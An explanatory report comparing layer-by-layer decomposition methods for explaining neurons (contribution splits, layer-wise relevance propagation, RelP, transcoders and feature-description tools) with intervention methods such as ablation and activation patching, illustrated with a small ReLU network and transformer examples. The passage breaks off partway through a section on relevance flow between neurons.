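# Explaining neurons by their inputs, layer by layer, compared with circuit analysis by intervention

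## Neurons, contributions and interventions

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetic units, called neurons. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs are right often enough, and the finished network is a long list of unlabeled numbers. There are two broad families of methods for studying how a network arrives at an output. A decomposition method divides a neuron's value into shares that belong to earlier neurons, then divides those neurons' values, and so on until every share belongs to one of the network's inputs. An intervention method overwrites a value inside the network, runs the rest of the computation, and compares the new output with the old one.

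Both families of methods are used to identify which parts of a network mattered for an output. They sometimes pick out different parts, but this need not mean that either is wrong, because they measure different things.

### Neurons and layers

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number, the weight of that input, and adds up the products. It also adds one number that does not depend on the input, the bias. The total is the neuron's pre-activation, z. A fixed function f, the nonlinearity, then turns z into the number the neuron outputs, its activation a:

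z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

a = f(z)

Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a neuron with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. Multiplying each input by its weight gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, and adding these products to the bias gives a pre-activation of 0.87. Each product is one input's contribution to the pre-activation. More than half of the pre-activation in this example comes from the bias, which doesn't depend on the inputs.

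The nonlinearity in the example is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and turns 0.87 into 0.70. A simpler and very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers such as 0.87 unchanged.

In a feedforward network, each neuron takes its inputs from the layer before and sends its activation to the layer after, with no loops. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Without a nonlinearity they would be pointless, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single threshold unit cannot compute "exclusive or", the function that is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network with two hidden ReLU neurons can compute it.

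### The example network

The network that serves as the running example from here on has two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − h2

All the weights into the hidden layer are 1, h1 has a bias of 0, and h2 has a bias of −1. Jurafsky and Martin use the same hidden layer, taken from a textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, in a network for "exclusive or" whose output is h1 − 2·h2. Changing the −2 to −1 gives a network for ordinary "or", whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1.

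| x1 | x2 | pre-activation of h1 | h1 | pre-activation of h2 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The activation of h1 is the number of inputs that are on. The activation of h2 is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise, so subtracting it from h1 reduces the count of 2 to 1. The ReLU changes only one value in the table, the pre-activation of h2 on input (0,0), from −1 to 0. Without the ReLUs, the output would be (x1 + x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1), which is 1 on every input, including (0,0), where it should be 0.

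This is a roundabout way to compute "or". A single threshold unit with two weights of 1 and no bias would do, so the hidden layer is there to give the methods something to explain. On the four possible inputs, the pair (h1, h2) takes only the values (0,0), (1,0) and (2,1). Inputs (0,1) and (1,0) both give (1,0), so nothing after the hidden layer can depend on which of the two inputs was on. No input produces a pair such as (2,0), but a researcher can produce it by overwriting h2.

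### The parts of a transformer

Present-day language models are transformers, and their neurons are part of a larger structure. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token position starts with a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, which stands for its token. In a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe what happens at one position as a residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP block, and each block takes the current vector as input and adds its output back to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the blocks so far. Models have from 12 to 96 or more of these layers.

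Each attention block contains several attention heads that work in parallel, and these heads are the only components that carry information from one token position to another. For a given position, a head computes a score for that position and each earlier one, then converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a learned matrix and adds the results in proportion to the weights. If we treat the weights as given, the head's output is a simple sum over positions, but the weights depend on the text in a much more complicated way.

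The MLP block processes each position separately. It is a feedforward network with one wide hidden layer: in the original transformer the residual stream had 512 numbers per position and the hidden layer had 2,048 neurons. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum with one term per neuron. If r is the vector that enters the block, k the input weights of a neuron and v its output weights, then

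activation of the neuron = g(r · k)

output of the block = the sum, over all neurons, of activation × v

where g is the nonlinearity. Every neuron thus adds a fixed vector v to the residual stream, and its activation sets how much of v to add. Recent models such as Llama 3 complicate the picture slightly with "gated" blocks, in which the activation is a product of two numbers.

In this report, "neuron" means one unit of this wide hidden layer. Others use the word more loosely. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work compared other units of analysis with the numbers in the block's output, after the multiplication by v, rather than with these hidden units. Ferrando and colleagues explain why the difference matters. If a network has two weight matrices with no nonlinearity between them, you can rotate the hidden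 vector in any direction, undo the rotation in the second matrix, and get exactly the same outputs, so a single coordinate of the hidden vector isn't special. A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. This makes individual neurons more likely to mean something on their own but doesn't guarantee it, and many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

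Before each block, the model normalises the vector by subtracting the mean of the entries, dividing by their standard deviation, and rescaling with learned numbers. Llama 2 and many later models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction. In both versions the divisor depends on the entire vector, so a change in any one component's output alters the scale at which the next block receives all the others. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

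### Two questions about a value

Suppose a language model gives a high logit to the word "are" after "The parents". The residual stream is a sum, and the unembedding multiplies it by a matrix, so the logit is also a sum, with a term for the embedding, each attention head and each MLP block. Ferrando and colleagues split this sum further, into terms for single neurons. A neuron's direct contribution to the logit is its activation times the dot product of its output weights with the unembedding vector for "are". The final normalisation fits into the sum if one treats its divisor as a constant, fixed at its value on this input. This method needs only the weights and the recorded activations, and it doesn't change the model's computation.

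Researchers can also test what would change if an internal value were different. They run the model, set the value to another number, let the later layers recompute, and measure how much the output changes, for instance in the difference between the logits of "are" and "is". They must first choose the replacement value, and there are two common ways to do so.

Ablation replaces a neuron's value with zero or with its average over a dataset, to remove whatever the value conveyed about the particular input. Zero is simpler, but Arora and colleagues warn that it may put the network in a state that doesn't occur in ordinary use.

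Activation patching replaces a unit's activation with the one it had on a counterfactual input, which differs from the original input in the respect under study. For example, to study grammatical number in "The parents", a researcher might run the model on "The parent" and copy a neuron's activation from that run into the run on "The parents".

(Some authors, Ferrando and colleagues among them, use "activation patching" for every kind of replacement, zero and average included. The narrower meaning applies here.)

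For a plain weighted sum, an input's contribution equals the drop in the total when that input is replaced with zero. Removing the third input from the neuron with pre-activation 0.87 lowers the total by 0.09, which is that input's contribution. With a nonlinearity, the contribution and the effect of removal can differ. On input (1,0) of the example network, x1 contributes 1 to the pre-activation of h2, the bias contributes −1, and h2 outputs 0. Setting x1 to 0 lowers the pre-activation to −1, but h2 still outputs 0. Much of the disagreement between the two families of methods comes from cases like this. A decomposition method needs a rule for handling the nonlinearity, and the weights alone do not determine which rule to use.

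Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, make the same distinction between observation-based methods, which leave the network as it is, and intervention-based ones. Observation may be weaker evidence because, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, information may be recoverable from a network's internal values even if the network doesn't use it. This objection applies most strongly to probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to read some property off the internal values. It applies less strongly to decomposition, since every term in a decomposition enters the network's own arithmetic.

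An intervention can show that a component matters to a behaviour without showing what the component does. Hu and colleagues call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role, and give an example from neuroscience. Suddenly silencing a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing at once, but after permanent damage to the region the bird loses its song only for a time and then recovers it. The sudden silencing also upsets circuits downstream, so its effect does not cleanly measure what the region itself does. Similarly, a researcher who overwrites a neuron measures that neuron together with the reaction of everything after it.

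### What "bottom-up" means

Researchers often describe methods that start from neurons as "bottom-up", a term with several meanings. Some use it for work that starts from the smallest parts of a model. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which argues for starting from high-level concepts, contrasts its top-down approach with work that begins by identifying small mechanisms and subsystems. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) uses "bottom-up" in much the same way, for research at the "microscopic level".

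Other authors use "bottom-up" to mean that the researcher begins without a hypothesis. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024) classes probing as top-down because "we know in advance what we are looking for". Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, apply the distinction to the order of work. A researcher working top-down proposes an algorithm for the task and then tries to match it to the network, while one working bottom-up first isolates a circuit, a small set of units and connections that seems to produce the behaviour, and then interprets it.

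Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, doubt that anyone works without a hypothesis. Researchers have to choose which components to examine, which conditions to vary and which behaviours to count as a response, and these choices are harder to test when they are left unstated. They point to the large projects that set out to map the brain's connections in fine detail, hoping that explanations of cognitive abilities would follow. Critics say those projects promised more than they delivered, partly because neural parts rarely match cognitive functions one to one. The same warning applies to any method that takes the single neuron as its unit of explanation.

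"Bottom-up" can also have a purely spatial meaning. Diagrams of networks usually put the input at the bottom of the page, and Jurafsky and Martin describe the token embedding as being "at the bottom of the stream". In this sense, a bottom-up method starts at the inputs and works forward.

These meanings of "bottom-up" and "top-down" do not match the division between decomposition and intervention. A researcher who ablates neurons one at a time with no theory in mind works bottom-up in two of the three senses, and finding a circuit by intervention is bottom-up for Sun and Toneva. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka instead apply "top-down" to the whole field, including interventions, though they also describe its practitioners as building upward from neurons and circuits.

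Here, a bottom-up decomposition explains each neuron by earlier units, and those units by still earlier ones, until only input features, the "bottom", remain. The calculation can run backward from the output or forward from the inputs, as long as the finished explanation rests on input features. No single method goes by this name, but several methods from different research communities fit the description. For the example network on input (1,1), such a method must explain the output, 2 − 1, in terms of h1 and h2, and explain the 2 and the 1 in terms of x1, x2 and the bias.

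## Splitting one neuron's input into contributions

Decomposition methods apply one operation to neuron after neuron: they split the neuron's pre-activation into the contributions of earlier units plus the bias. Because a pre-activation is a sum, the split is exact. On input (1,1) of the example network, the pre-activation of h2 is

1 + 1 − 1 = 1

where the first 1 comes from x1, the second from x2, and the −1 from the bias. The terms add up to the value they explain, a property called conservation.

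An explanation in terms of the inputs alone would have to either divide the bias of −1 between x1 and x2 or leave it out, and the sum doesn't determine which to do. The split also applies only to the pre-activation, the value before the ReLU.

### The same split in a transformer

Because the residual stream is a sum, the pre-activation of a neuron in a transformer has a term for every component that added something to the stream earlier. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write this out ("FFN", for feedforward network, is another name for the MLP block). Suppose each earlier component adds a fixed vector v to the stream, multiplied by a number c that depends on the text. If k stands for the neuron's input weights and b for its bias, then

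z = b + [c₁(k · v₁) + c₂(k · v₂) + …] / Z

For an earlier neuron, c is its activation and v its output weights. For embeddings and the biases of earlier blocks, c is 1. An attention block supplies one component for each number that enters its last matrix (768 in GPT-2 small), where c is the number and v is the matrix column it multiplies. Z is the divisor from the normalisation step. The rest of that step is linear, so one can fold it into k, v and b beforehand.

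Each term has a part fixed by training, k · v, and a part that changes with the text, c/Z. The first part measures how strongly a component would push the neuron if the component were active, and a researcher can compute it without running the model.

The formula is exact for a given text, but treating its terms as separate effects requires holding Z fixed, and Z depends on the whole stream. A component that affects the neuron only through Z gets a contribution of 0, even if removing it would change the pre-activation. Suppose two components supply 6 and −2 before the division, Z is 2, and there is no bias. Their contributions are 3 and −1, and the pre-activation is 2. A third component whose vector is perpendicular to k contributes 0, but if removing it lowered Z from 2 to 1, the pre-activation would rise to 4.

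Attention requires a second assumption. The numbers that an attention block supplies are mixtures of information from several token positions, and an explanation in terms of the input has to say which positions. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, follow the standard practice of freezing the attention weights at the values the model computed on this text. The contribution of position p through one head, before division by Z, is then

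attention weight on p × (k · Wx)

where x is the residual stream at position p and W is the head's learned matrix. This accounts for what the head carried over from p, but leaves open why the head gave p so much weight. If an earlier neuron's only effect is to make a head attend to "parents" and not to some other noun, its contribution through that head is zero. Dunefsky and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method.

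### Gated neurons

The gated neurons of most current open models have two weighted sums where older neurons have one. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that use a gated design called SwiGLU. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, write the activation of such a neuron as

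activation = Swish(gate sum) × linear sum

where Swish is a smooth relative of the ReLU. Both sums run over the same earlier components, with different weights, and each splits exactly. Their product does not.

Take two components, A and B, and for simplicity let the gate pass positive numbers unchanged. The activation below is 3 × 2 = 6.

| | A | B | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| share of the gate sum | 2 | 1 | 3 |
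| share of the linear sum | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| share of the activation, gate sum held at 3 | 9 | −3 | 6 |
| share of the activation, linear sum held at 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

Both ways of dividing the 6 satisfy conservation, but B's contribution is negative in one and positive in the other. A researcher who reports B's contribution to a gated neuron has to say which sum they froze.

The signs of both sums also matter. When the gate sum is large and the linear sum is negative, the activation is strongly negative, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. A slightly negative gate sum gives a slightly negative Swish value, which reverses the effect of the linear sum. Gerstner and Schütze examined the weights of 12 models and found many neurons whose two input weight vectors are nearly perpendicular but seem to represent the same concept, which they call "double checking". An earlier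 component can match such a neuron's concept in one sum and add nothing to the other.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) offers a simplification that holds for strong activations but not for weak ones. At high values the gate function hardly alters its input, so the activation is close to the plain product of the two sums. The neuron then responds mainly to one direction in the stream, which is the linear weights plus the gate weights if the activation is positive, and the linear weights minus the gate weights if it is negative. The match with that direction is an ordinary weighted sum, so it can be split without choosing what to freeze. In the table, A would get 5 and B would get 0.

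### How many earlier components a neuron needs

A neuron late in a model has tens of thousands of terms in its sum, which is far too many for a person to read. Knittel and Pfister asked whether a small part of them is enough to determine what the neuron does. They ranked the earlier components of every neuron by a relevance score, the variance of a component's contribution across many texts:

relevance = (k · v)² × variance of c/Z

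The variance score measures how much a component's contribution to the neuron's value changes from one text to another. A component that always contributes the same amount scores zero, even if that amount is large, because it works like a bias. In the example network, the bias of h2 contributes −1 on every input and would score 0, while x1 contributes 0 or 1 equally often and would score 1/4. The score treats each component separately, so two components could both rank high even if their contributions always cancel.

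They then tested the ranking by ablation. For each neuron, they kept the embeddings and the top-ranked components at their actual values and replaced every other component with its average. This changes only the neuron's own sum, leaving the layers in between and Z unchanged. They ran the test on the four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer gated model. For the gated neurons in this test, they explained only the gate sum. They computed the averages and variances on one part of MiniPile, a varied collection of text, and took the test texts from another.

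With 10% of the components kept, the recomputed pre-activations correlated strongly with the real ones in all five models. The second measure, AUROC, is how well the recomputed value separates texts on which the neuron's activation exceeds 0.5 from the rest. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Most layers stayed above 0.9 with only 5% of the components. In the first layer, keeping even 1% reduced performance little, because the token and position embeddings supply most of the sum. Qwen's middle layers did noticeably worse than its early and late ones.

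A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 small has about 43,000 earlier neurons and attention components, so 5% of them is still more than 2,000. Knittel and Pfister point out that most neurons are inactive on any given text. If 5% of the earlier neurons are active and 10% are relevant to this neuron, about 0.5% are both. In GPT-2 small that is roughly 170 neurons, a long list but one a person could read. When Knittel and Pfister also set all but the most active 5% or 15% of earlier neurons to a typical inactive value, the results hardly changed.

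Most of the ranking's success comes from the weights. In three of the GPT-2 models, ranking by k · v alone did almost as well as the full score in the middle layer, while ranking by variance alone did clearly worse in every model. A random quarter of the components gave an AUROC of only about 0.7 to 0.86. The relevant components came disproportionately from the layers just before the neuron. In three of the five models, almost none came from the first attention block.

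Small errors in single neurons might add up, so Knittel and Pfister also applied all the masks in every layer at once. They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. Perplexity barely changed at moderate levels of masking. As the masks tightened, the neuron-specific ranking lost its advantage over keeping the components with the highest variance. This happened when between 10% and 5% of components were kept in the two smaller GPT-2 models, about 15% in the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen, where the masks covered both sums of each gated neuron. The threshold was higher in the larger GPT-2 models, which is a reason for caution about models hundreds of times bigger.

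The experiment shows that the selected components are sufficient, on average over ordinary text, to reproduce a neuron's behaviour. They may not be necessary, since another set might do as well, and Knittel and Pfister call their percentages upper bounds. Because perplexity is an average, it could hide damage to particular tasks.

### First-layer neurons explained from the weights

Knittel and Pfister's split stops at the attention outputs, without tracing them to particular tokens. For some heads it is possible to go further and replace the frozen attention pattern with a formula. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, does this for the first layer of GPT-2 small, where attention depends only on the tokens and their positions. The weight that a head gives to position i is approximately

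posᵢ × content(token at i) / D

Here posᵢ is the weight that position i would get if all tokens were the same, and the content factor raises or lowers it for the actual token. D is the sum of pos × content over all positions, and dividing by it makes the weights add up to one. D is the only part that depends on the whole text. If it were constant, each token's contribution to a neuron could be calculated separately.

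Gibson argues that D is nearly constant for heads that spread their attention widely and whose attention depends little on content. If the tokens are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the variance of D is about the variance of the content factor times the sum of the squared pos values. That sum is 1/500 for a head that spreads its attention evenly over 500 positions and 1 for a head that attends to a single position. Tokens in real text are not independent draws, so Gibson also measured D on 1,000 web texts. It was moderately stable, with outliers such as computer code, which has an unusual share of common function words like "the" and "of".

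Six heads fit the description. Gibson took their D values from a single "calibration text", fixed the current token as "the" in the middle of the context window, and obtained the six heads' joint contribution to a neuron's pre-activation as

pos₁ × C(token 1) + pos₂ × C(token 2) + …

C has one number for each token in the vocabulary, and one can interpret the neuron by looking at the tokens with the highest and lowest values. For neuron 704, the highest include "London", "favour", "centre" and "whilst", and the lowest include "color", "mom", "Texas" and "gotten". The neuron responds to Commonwealth as opposed to American English. It was not active on the calibration text, so this finding came from the weights and not from examples of the neuron firing. The same procedure found neurons for astronomy, religion, elections and programming, among hundreds of others.

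How far off can this be? Gibson bounds the error that comes from separating position and content:

error ≤ T × (largest − smallest single-token contribution)

T is the share of attention that the approximate pattern puts in the wrong places, and it was typically 0.05. At that value, if single-token contributions to a neuron range over 10 units, the error is at most 0.5. This bound covers only the first step, so it leaves out any error from borrowing D values from another text, using a single set of pos values for all six heads, or assuming that the normalisation before the MLP block depends only on the current token and its position.

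The measured accuracy of the whole chain is therefore more informative. Over 1,000 texts, the median neuron's approximate contribution had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one and left 14% of its variance unexplained. The errors are systematic on unusual texts. On the Bible, for example, the formula underestimates the input to a neuron for religious text. Gibson recommends the method for finding a neuron's qualitative role, which seems right. Even then, the table describes only six heads' share of the input, not the neuron's entire pre-activation. Many newer models encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads, so a head may attend more to one token than another at some positions but not at others. Position and content can then no longer be treated separately.

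### Transcoders

The same split works for learned features, which researchers get by training a second model to re-express a network's activations. A transcoder is one such model. It learns to produce an MLP block's output from the block's input, using a much wider hidden layer in which only a few units, its features, are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. Dunefsky and colleagues train transcoders to minimise the squared error of the output plus a penalty on the total activation.

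If an earlier and a later MLP block both have transcoders, the direct contribution of a feature in the earlier one to a feature in the later one is

activation of the earlier feature × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector)

up to the normalisation factor. The activation depends on the text and the dot product doesn't. This is the formula for neurons with new names, and what transcoders add is the way they treat the MLP block in between. Sparse autoencoders, the more common source of learned features, re-express the activations at one point in the network. To get from a feature before an MLP block to one after it, a researcher must pass through all the block's neurons, and their response to a small change depends on the text. The connection is therefore different for every input.

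Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that matters to a later feature on one text. We can't tell from that one text whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. A dot product fixed by the weights is the same for every text, so it might give a general answer.

They tested how much they could learn this way by interpreting features of GPT-2 small without looking at any of the text that activates them. For one late-layer feature, the largest contributions came from features that, judging by the weights, represented semicolons, years such as 1973, surnames, and an opening parenthesis. They guessed that the feature was active on semicolons in academic citations, and the hidden examples confirmed it. This is a good demonstration, but they present only a few such cases and no general success rate.

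However, a transcoder only approximates the block it replaces. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) adds an error term for each text to make up the difference, and freezes attention patterns and normalisation. Every remaining dependency is then linear, and the direct effects are exact for the substitute network with its frozen parts. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) includes the errors in its diagram as sources, alongside the token embeddings, so an error's contribution to a feature cannot be traced further back. Splitting the input between neurons leaves no such error. Whether neurons or learned features are the better unit is a separate dispute.

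### WeightLens and CircuitLens

*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses each half of the transcoder formula to describe features automatically. Its WeightLens method uses the half that depends only on the weights. For each feature, it finds the tokens whose embeddings have an exceptionally large dot product with the encoder vector. It also finds earlier features with exceptionally strong connections to the feature and adds the tokens that describe them. It then runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps those that activate the feature. WeightLens needs neither a collection of texts nor a language model to write the descriptions.

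The final check matters because strong connections can be meaningless. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B is active on the word "all", but the embeddings that match it best are those of "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. A large dot product has no effect unless the earlier unit is active at the right time. The same feature also has a very strong connection from a layer 18 feature whose best-matching tokens are forms of "all", and this connection made a large contribution when the model processed "The team completed all". The check can also discard too much. A feature for plotting code has a strong connection from a feature for words like "plots", but those words alone don't activate the plotting-code feature, so WeightLens drops them and keeps the unrelated token "receptor".

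WeightLens found a confirmed description for 58.8% of transcoder features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Most of the other features seem to depend on context. In Gemma and Llama, the confirmed share drops in the middle layers.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared WeightLens descriptions with ones that a language model writes after seeing the texts on which a feature is most active. Averaged over ten layers of Gemma, the WeightLens descriptions scored 0.63 for clarity, against 0.50 for the better of two rival methods. Clarity measures how well a language model can use a description to write new texts that activate the feature. The WeightLens descriptions scored lower for purity, 0.54 against 0.67. Purity is lower when the feature is also active on text that doesn't fit its description.

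CircuitLens explains features that depend on context, using the contributions to each feature on particular texts. It computes how much each earlier token contributed through each attention head and hides the tokens that did not matter. It then groups the texts by which features and heads contributed, and a language model describes each group. One feature in layer 12 was active on a wide range of nouns with no obvious theme. Its contributions through attention came from words such as "the", "this" and "former", or from earlier mentions of the same thing, which suggests that the feature marks references to something already mentioned. Features in layer 7 had 4.5 such groups on average, compared with 1.05 in layer 0, so the same feature often becomes active for several different reasons.

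On 2.3 billion tokens of text, CircuitLens descriptions averaged 0.62 for clarity, compared with 0.43 for the better competing method. With about a hundredth of the text and a different sampling method, CircuitLens no longer had an advantage in clarity. Contributions evidently help identify what activated a feature, but the method still needs many examples.

None of the descriptions did well when tested by intervention. Golimblevskaia and colleagues amplified or removed single features and had a language model judge whether the described concept became more or less common in the output. On a scale from 0 to 1, no method averaged above 0.15 in any layer. The researchers attribute the low scores to redundancy, since other features can make up for a change in one, and suggest intervening on groups of features instead.

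## Passing relevance back from a neuron to the inputs

A one-layer split explains a neuron in terms of earlier neurons, which also need explaining. Splitting those the same way, and then the ones before them, soon becomes unmanageable because the number of paths multiplies with depth. In the example network, each input has two paths to the output, one through h1 and one through h2. In a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, every input has a billion.

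The nonlinearity is another obstacle because the split stops at a neuron's pre-activation. A method that continues past the neuron needs a rule for dividing the neuron's output among its inputs.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method for image classifiers that avoids listing paths. LRP gives every neuron one number, its relevance, which covers all the paths from that neuron to the output. The amount of computation then grows with the number of connections, which is about two million between the three hidden layers above.

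The procedure runs backward from the output:

1. Run the network on the input and record every activation. Choose an output to explain, and set its relevance to its value.
2. Give each neuron's pre-activation the same relevance as its activation. This is the rule for the nonlinearity.
3. Divide that relevance among the neuron's inputs in proportion to their contributions to the pre-activation.
4. Add up what each earlier unit receives from all the neurons it feeds, and repeat from step 2 until only inputs remain.

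If unit i has the value xᵢ and connects to neuron j with the weight wᵢⱼ, steps 3 and 4 amount to

Rᵢ = the sum, over all neurons j in the next layer, of (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

where R is relevance and z is the pre-activation. A negative relevance counts against the output in question. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to a text classifier, repeats the calculation separately for each class the classifier could choose.

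The proof that LRP conserves the total takes one line. The inputs of neuron j together receive

(x₁w₁ⱼ + x₂w₂ⱼ + …) / zⱼ × Rⱼ = (zⱼ − bⱼ) / zⱼ × Rⱼ

and if the bias receives its own share, bⱼ/zⱼ × Rⱼ, the two amounts add up to Rⱼ. No neuron loses or creates relevance, so the relevance of any layer, plus whatever biases have absorbed on the way, equals the output. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that the inputs alone add up to the output only if all the biases are zero. They suggest setting them to zero as a check on one's code.

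If z is close to 0, the shares become very large. Most versions therefore add a small number ε, with the same sign as z, to the denominator, which also absorbs some relevance. The amount is not always negligible. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* sets ε to 1 in the last layer of networks that classify tissue images. In the example network on input (1,1), an ε of 1 in the output layer would absorb half of the output.

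### Why both inputs receive zero

For the input (1,1), the output is 2 − 1 = 1. Without ε, the first step gives h1 a relevance of 2 and h2 a relevance of −1. The pre-activation of h1 is 1 + 1 = 2, so x1 and x2 each receive 1 from h1. The pre-activation of h2 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so x1 and x2 each receive −1 from h2, and the bias receives −1 × −1 = +1.

| | from h1 | from h2 | total |
|---|---|---|---|
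| x1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| bias of h2 | | 1 | 1 |
| total | 2 | −1 | 1 |

Conservation holds, but the bias receives all the relevance and the inputs receive none. These values make sense even for a network that computes "or", because on this input each relevance equals the effect of removing that item alone. If we set either input to 0, the output stays at 1 because the other input is still on. If we remove the bias of h2, h2 rises to 2 and the output falls to 0. On (1,0), where x1 alone keeps the output on, x1 receives the full relevance of 1.

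We can't always add the relevances of inputs to predict the effect of setting them all to 0. Here the two inputs have a combined relevance of 0, but setting both to 0 lowers the output by 1. When both are 0, the ReLU of h2 cuts off a negative value, and the proportions recorded on (1,1) no longer apply.

The totals also hide some of the computation. Each input supports the output through h1 and opposes it through h2, and these effects cancel when LRP adds them up. Merging paths makes the method practical to run, but it leaves the map of input relevances blank in this example. The relevances of the hidden neurons, 2 and −1, are more informative.

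One could also divide the bias of h2 equally between its two inputs before sharing out the relevance. Each input would then receive 1 from h1 and −1/2 from h2, for a total of 1/2. This answer is closer to what most people would expect. It also conserves the output, so conservation does not show which answer is better.

### RelP and the linear copy of a transformer

A transformer also contains normalisation, attention, smooth nonlinearities and, in gated models, products of two sums. According to Arras and colleagues, the early applications of LRP to transformers in 2022 did not pass relevance through the MLP blocks, and the first complete version appeared in 2023. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the same approach to score components inside a language model. Its method, relevance patching, replaces the model with a linear copy that gives the same output on one input.

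A linear copy lets us use gradients to calculate how much each internal value contributes to the output. The software that trains neural networks can compute, in a single backward pass, how fast the output would change if each internal value changed slightly. This rate is the slope of the output with respect to that value. In a linear model, multiplying a value by its slope gives its contribution, and the contributions in a layer add up to the output, apart from biases.

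In a nonlinear model, the contributions, each an input multiplied by its slope, need not add up to the output. For the product of 3 and 2, the slope is 2 with respect to the 3 and 3 with respect to the 2, so each factor contributes 6 and the total is 12, twice the product. With normalisation, the total is too small. Doubling every entry of a vector leaves the normalised vector practically unchanged, so the contributions of the entries add up to about zero. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call this "relevance collapse".

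RelP avoids these errors by holding some quantities constant at the values they had on the input:

| Operation | What it computes | Treatment in the linear copy |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | each entry divided by the vector's root mean square | freeze the divisor |
| SiLU (another name for Swish) | x × sigmoid(x) | freeze sigmoid(x) |
| attention | a weighted sum over positions | freeze the weights |
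| gated neuron | a product of two sums | halve the slope of each factor |

The last line is the half rule, which settles how to divide a gated neuron's activation between its inputs. In the earlier example, component B contributed −3 to an activation of 6 with one sum frozen and +2 with the other frozen. The half rule averages the two results, giving A 6.5 and B −0.5. Averaging is a convention, and *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) lets the researcher choose any two weights that add up to 1. In this example, B's contribution is negative if the path through the linear sum gets more than 40% of the weight, and positive if it gets less.

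One ordinary forward pass and one backward pass through the copy then give every neuron a score:

score = activation × slope of the output in the linear copy

A researcher who has a counterfactual input can replace the neuron's activation with the difference between its activations on the original and counterfactual inputs. This version estimates the effect of activation patching, and for MLP outputs its estimates were much closer than those from ordinary gradients.

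In a ReLU network without the extra operations, the linear copy reproduces LRP exactly. On (1,1) both ReLUs pass their inputs through unchanged, so the copy is y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 + x2 − 1) = 1, and its slopes with respect to x1 and x2 are zero. Arras and colleagues prove the equivalence for transformers too. Their version of the gradient shortcut ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as software that applies the rules layer by layer.

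Arora and colleagues applied RelP to single neurons and to the connections between them. To find out what drives a neuron, they start the backward pass at that neuron instead of at the output. If they also block the MLP blocks in between, they get the direct contribution of an earlier neuron. Otherwise they get its total contribution, including paths through other neurons. They then compute how much of the output flows through a connection:

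flow = (contribution to the later neuron / its activation) × score of the later neuron

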